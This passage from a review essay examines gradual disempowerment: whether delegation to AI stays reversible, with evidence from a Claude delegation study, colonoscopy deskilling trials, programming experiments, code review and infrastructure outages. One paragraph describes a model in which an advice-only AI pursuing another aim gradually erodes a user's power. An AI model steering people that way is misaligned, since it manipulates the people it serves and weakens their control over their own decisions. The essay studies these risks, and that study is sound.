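They give no numbers, but an invented example shows why the last term, *G*, matters. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and people would avoid permanent loss in 80 percent of such cases, the first term is 2 percent. If *G* is 3 percent, the total is 5 percent, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", which is different from having a legal right to reverse it. A hospital may be free to cancel its contract for a diagnostic program but unable to manage without it if no doctor can read the scans. They recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. The backup must not share the weakness of the system it replaces, as a second AI built on the same model might.

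This is the most practical reply to Kaczynski, who wrote as if dependence could only grow. It works best where an organisation has no cheaper rivals, as with a public water company, or where a rule binds everyone, as with pilots' simulator tests. Kulveit and colleagues would object that a backup costs money every year and appears useless until someone needs it. The more valuable AI becomes, the more companies and countries will want to evade rules that restrain it. A country that kept thousands of people in practice might fall behind one that did not, so national rules may not last without international ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe limits on AI's influence as mostly "stopgaps" and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

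A backup also restores only the ability to do a task. It would help a hospital that lost its diagnostic program, but it would not give citizens back their influence over a state that no longer needed their taxes.

### Doubts about definitions and evidence

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before machines could replace people in most jobs, institutions would still need people, and much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would fail. The assumption is reasonable for now, since progress had not stopped by late 2026. The dependence argument relies on it less, because a bank whose staff have forgotten how to approve loans depends on its software even if the software never improves again.

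People may also lose influence while they still appear to be doing the work, in which case employment figures would look normal. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people are likely to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent machines. A faster team will win business even if its output reflects its members' values less faithfully than their unaided work would.

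Several papers have tried to make the idea more exact. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel (2026)* formally models one person who takes advice from an AI that cannot act by itself. In the model, the AI's influence can grow as the person comes to rely on it. An AI that only answers questions can therefore erode someone's power if it is pursuing some other aim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance (2026)* adds governments' neglect of the long term to the list of causes.

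Researchers still do not agree on what counts as disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* discusses Kulveit and colleagues alongside the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways of losing power. AI might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by becoming the main influence on humanity's future. One can happen without the others. For example, people with no say in politics could still have generous incomes, and some of them might not mind being disenfranchised.

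*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* says that gradual disempowerment lacks a clear formal definition even for armed forces, where orders and authority are written down. It warns that commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had given away their authority, and suggests looking for trends over time.

Kulveit and colleagues propose watching trends such as the share of income that goes to workers, the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. All of these are hard to interpret. American workers' share of national income has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, mostly before companies had modern AI, and economists disagree about why. Laws were growing longer before AI could draft them. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice nine times in ten may be using a good tool well or may have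 stopped thinking. To find out which, someone would have to take the tool away for a while and see how the doctor performs.

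## Evidence of dependence on machine decisions in medicine, programming and infrastructure

Researchers have begun to measure how readily people let AI decide for them, and how well they perform after losing access to it. Kaczynski argued that people would hand over decisions, lose the ability to make them, and finally become too dependent on the machines to switch them off. There is fairly good evidence that people hand over decisions and learn less when they do. The evidence is mixed on whether experts lose existing skills, and there is hardly any on whether a society could take its decisions back.

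### Personal decisions handed to Claude

The largest study of delegation is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, one of them also from Anthropic. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered if a conversation led them to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

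A transcript seldom reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model set aside conversations with no bearing on the question, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "moderate" meant that a user regularly delegated significant but isolated decisions, and "severe" meant that a user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

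| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 110 involved moderate or severe delegation of actions. Many of these users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the text with few changes, and came back for the next message. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

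The grades are approximate. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings dropped below average when users had evidently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Kaczynski expected people to delegate because machines would bring better results, but users in these conversations were often pleased before they had seen any results.

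About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs that a user had actually acted against their own values. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude about it. But if the grader wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, more than half of the 270 would be mistakes.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. People may have been relying on Claude more, or different people may have been submitting ratings, but the data are not enough to tell which.

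The study's main limitation for the dependence argument is that it leaves out some kinds of reliance on machines. A programmer who lets Claude write an entire program counts as "none", because the task is technical. The researchers also do not count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That standard is reasonable for judging whether one person is living by their own values, but less so for a shipping industry, which would be in trouble if GPS failed and no navigator could manage without it.

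The study also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone could have managed without Claude. Its closest evidence is a measure of reliance, in which users appeared unable to function without the AI in about one conversation in 2,500. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Many of these users were in distress for other reasons, so they may have been using Claude to cope with problems it did not cause.

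### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. It is easiest to measure in work where performance is already recorded, such as colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals record the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the screen.

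Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

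Other explanations are harder to exclude, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The largest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if their earlier figures were partly luck. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything else that changed that winter.

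In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any AI. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less careful that the AI could not make up the difference. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall in the examinations without AI was not due to deskilling. The gap is also small enough to be chance.

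The fall was also oddly fast. The 19 doctors had practised for nearly 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They are unlikely to have forgotten a fifth of what they knew in three months. A lapse of attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when AI was helping. In correspondence about the study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov described such doctors as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". If inattention is the cause, the loss may be easy to reverse, since a doctor can start paying attention again much sooner than a novice can learn the job.

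### The Norwegian trial that found no deskilling

A trial in Norway tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less precise measure than counting those with adenomas, because doctors judge polyp size by eye.

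| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them may have been stronger, and it may fade once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is less likely to come from rivalry between research groups.

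This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI also gave them no measurable benefit while it was on. Some doctors found its sound signal annoying and may have largely ignored it. People who do not rely on a machine have no reason to lose skill because of it, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to people who do.

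The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI and may have relied on it. After it was removed, their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate, once researchers adjusted for changes in their patients. They had not lost skill or clearly gained any from using the AI, although three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for proper trials. They also mentioned aviation, where the evidence is older. In a simulator test of 126 airline pilots, published in 2016, long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew by hand less accurately than short-haul pilots. Skills probably fade with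 disuse, but there is not yet a good estimate of how fast this happens in medicine.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to calling the change deskilling. They prefer "skill reallocation", because a doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it would need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

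The Polish figures cannot show whether anything useful replaced the lost vigilance. They also do not show that patients were harmed, because the doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods.

### Skills that people never acquire

Unlike experienced doctors, who already have a skill to lose, people who start work with AI available may never develop one. Randomized experiments have studied this risk.

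Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

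The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions first, then let it write | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Let it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Let it write, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
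| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned nearly as much as those without it. But they chose to work that way, and may have learned more than other AI users in any case. The groups are also tiny. The randomized comparison between people with and without the assistant is much more trustworthy, but everyone took the quiz right after the tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job.

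In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a similar result from a larger experiment in Turkish high schools. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not measurably lower exam scores. How much people learn therefore depends on what the AI does for them, which a school or an employer can choose.

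In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who asked did worse in the final round. The comparison between those who asked and those who didn't was not randomized, and people who were struggling had more reason to ask. The effect of price is more worrying in the long run, because AI help has been getting cheaper for years.

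Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on teams for the leading international student contests. Those contests ban AI, so competitors who let it do their practice for them would probably not qualify. An exam without AI can therefore show who has learned and gives people a reason to learn, but it does not help those who never take one.

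Shen and Tamkin also found a practical obstacle to such exams. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They explicitly warned the next group, and about 25 percent still used it. These were crowd workers who had good reason to finish quickly, so the results don't show that they were unable to work without AI. But a hospital or company that schedules practice without AI may have to check that people switch it off.

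### AI-written code and the people who review it

AI companies were among the first to let AI write most of their code, so that code is a sensible place to look for work that has become too complex for people to follow.

In January 2026 Anthropic said AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code. The next month Google, a much larger company with far more old code, said AI agents wrote about half of its code and engineers reviewed it. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These figures come from companies that sell AI programming tools, and counting lines gives a routine test the same weight as critical security software. The figures also don't show who decides what the code should do.

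It is less clear how closely people read the code that AI writes. Boris Cherny, who leads the team behind Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that the tool had written every line he had contributed in the previous 30 days, adding about 40,000 lines. A common guideline limits reviewers to 500 lines an hour, so a careful reading would take 80 hours, or half a working month. This is possible but would leave little time for anything else, and most engineers presumably do not read that carefully.

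Anthropic surveyed 132 of its technical staff in August 2025, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to AI. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check the rest. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these answers may be out of date.

In March 2026 Anthropic released an AI system that reviews code. After the company began using it internally, the share of proposed changes that received substantial review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. Either human reviewers had been approving many changes that had problems, or the AI comments on things that people had sensibly ignored. A person still has to approve each change, but that person may be relying on an AI's review of code that another AI wrote.

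None of this shows that the code has become too complex for people to understand. No laboratory has published a test of whether its engineers could explain or repair their systems without AI. A company could run such a test without much difficulty by planting known faults in AI-written code and recording each year how many its reviewers found, with and without AI. Airports use a similar method to check whether security staff are paying attention, inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans.

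### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known evidence of the harm that switching off computers would do comes from accidental failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. One insurance firm estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

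People fell back on older methods where they could. British family doctors wrote notes on paper, and some airline staff in India wrote out boarding passes. This worked tolerably for a day or two, though much more slowly. But an airline cannot reassign thousands of crew members by hand, and crew scheduling was one of the last systems Delta restored.

Crew scheduling came closest to dependence on a machine's decisions, since the software works out who should fly where. In the rest of the episode, people depended heavily on computers to store and send information, but doctors without their records still knew how to treat patients.

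### The outages of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, an outage at Microsoft interrupted email and other office services around the world. Two days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for about five hours. CBS News, citing sources, reported in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had made it restart and crash. ABC News called it the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years in *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had technical failures that month.

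Many people suspected that the outages were connected, but the government said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system around the same time was separate. In the same article, a man who makes videos about politics said the outages had made people realise "how many parts of their lives they've handed over" to systems they do not understand.

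He was right about computers, but the grounding is poor evidence of dependence on machine judgment. Air traffic controllers still knew how to direct aircraft, but they had lost the network they work through, so officials kept aircraft on the ground. The problem is not new. The previous nationwide stop was in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots malfunctioned, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The latest stop followed years of equipment failures and staff shortages, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026).

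AI may have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding so many security flaws that companies and agencies are rushing to install patches, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this rush can itself cause failures. Organisations risk an attack if they delay a patch, but installing it quickly leaves less time to test it. This makes infrastructure harder to run, and people could respond by handing more decisions to machines, adding staff or improving testing.

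### When Italy lost ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

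The first result did not hold up well. Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Programmers could evidently manage without ChatGPT then, but it was only four months old and could not do much of their work. The same ban in late 2026 would test their dependence far more seriously, but nobody has tried it.

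### What irreversible delegation would look like

Usage figures cannot show whether people could stop using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between the stock of skill and its formation. Companies can see their staff using skills they already have, but cannot easily tell whether newcomers are acquiring any. A firm whose senior programmers all learned before AI might seem to have enough skilled staff for 20 years and then find, as they retire, that nobody can replace them. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and usually over short periods.

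How quickly a country could rebuild a skill depends on how many experts remain. Suppose a country needs 1,000 doctors who can read scans without AI, and each expert can train one other person in five years. If 500 experts remain, the country can get back to 1,000 in five years. If 125 remain, it needs three rounds of training, which take 15 years even if no expert retires in the meantime. If none remain, people would have to relearn the skill from books and old scans. Recovery becomes very slow well before it becomes impossible, and by counting the experts, the country could notice the decline while there was still time to train more.

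People could usually stop relying on machines gradually, though Kaczynski wrote as though they would have to turn the machines off all at once. A hospital can keep its AI running while doctors relearn the work, and switch it off when they are ready. A sudden stop is necessary only if the machine fails or becomes dangerous. In that case, it matters whether people can recover within the time they can wait. Patients can often wait two weeks for a routine scan, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

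The most direct way to measure dependence would be to switch an AI off in randomly chosen places, long enough for people to practise working without it. Norway's trial did something similar with 13 doctors, though not at random. If performance dropped but recovered within weeks, delegation would be reversible for that task. If performance stayed low after months of practice and retraining, and recovery took longer each time the experiment was repeated, that would be good evidence that delegation was becoming harder to reverse. Refusing to run the experiment because a month without AI would be too dangerous would also suggest dependence.

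Even this would test only whether people can do the work, not whether anyone with the authority to switch the machine off would be willing to. A government could keep thousands of capable officials in reserve and still follow the AI's advice every time.
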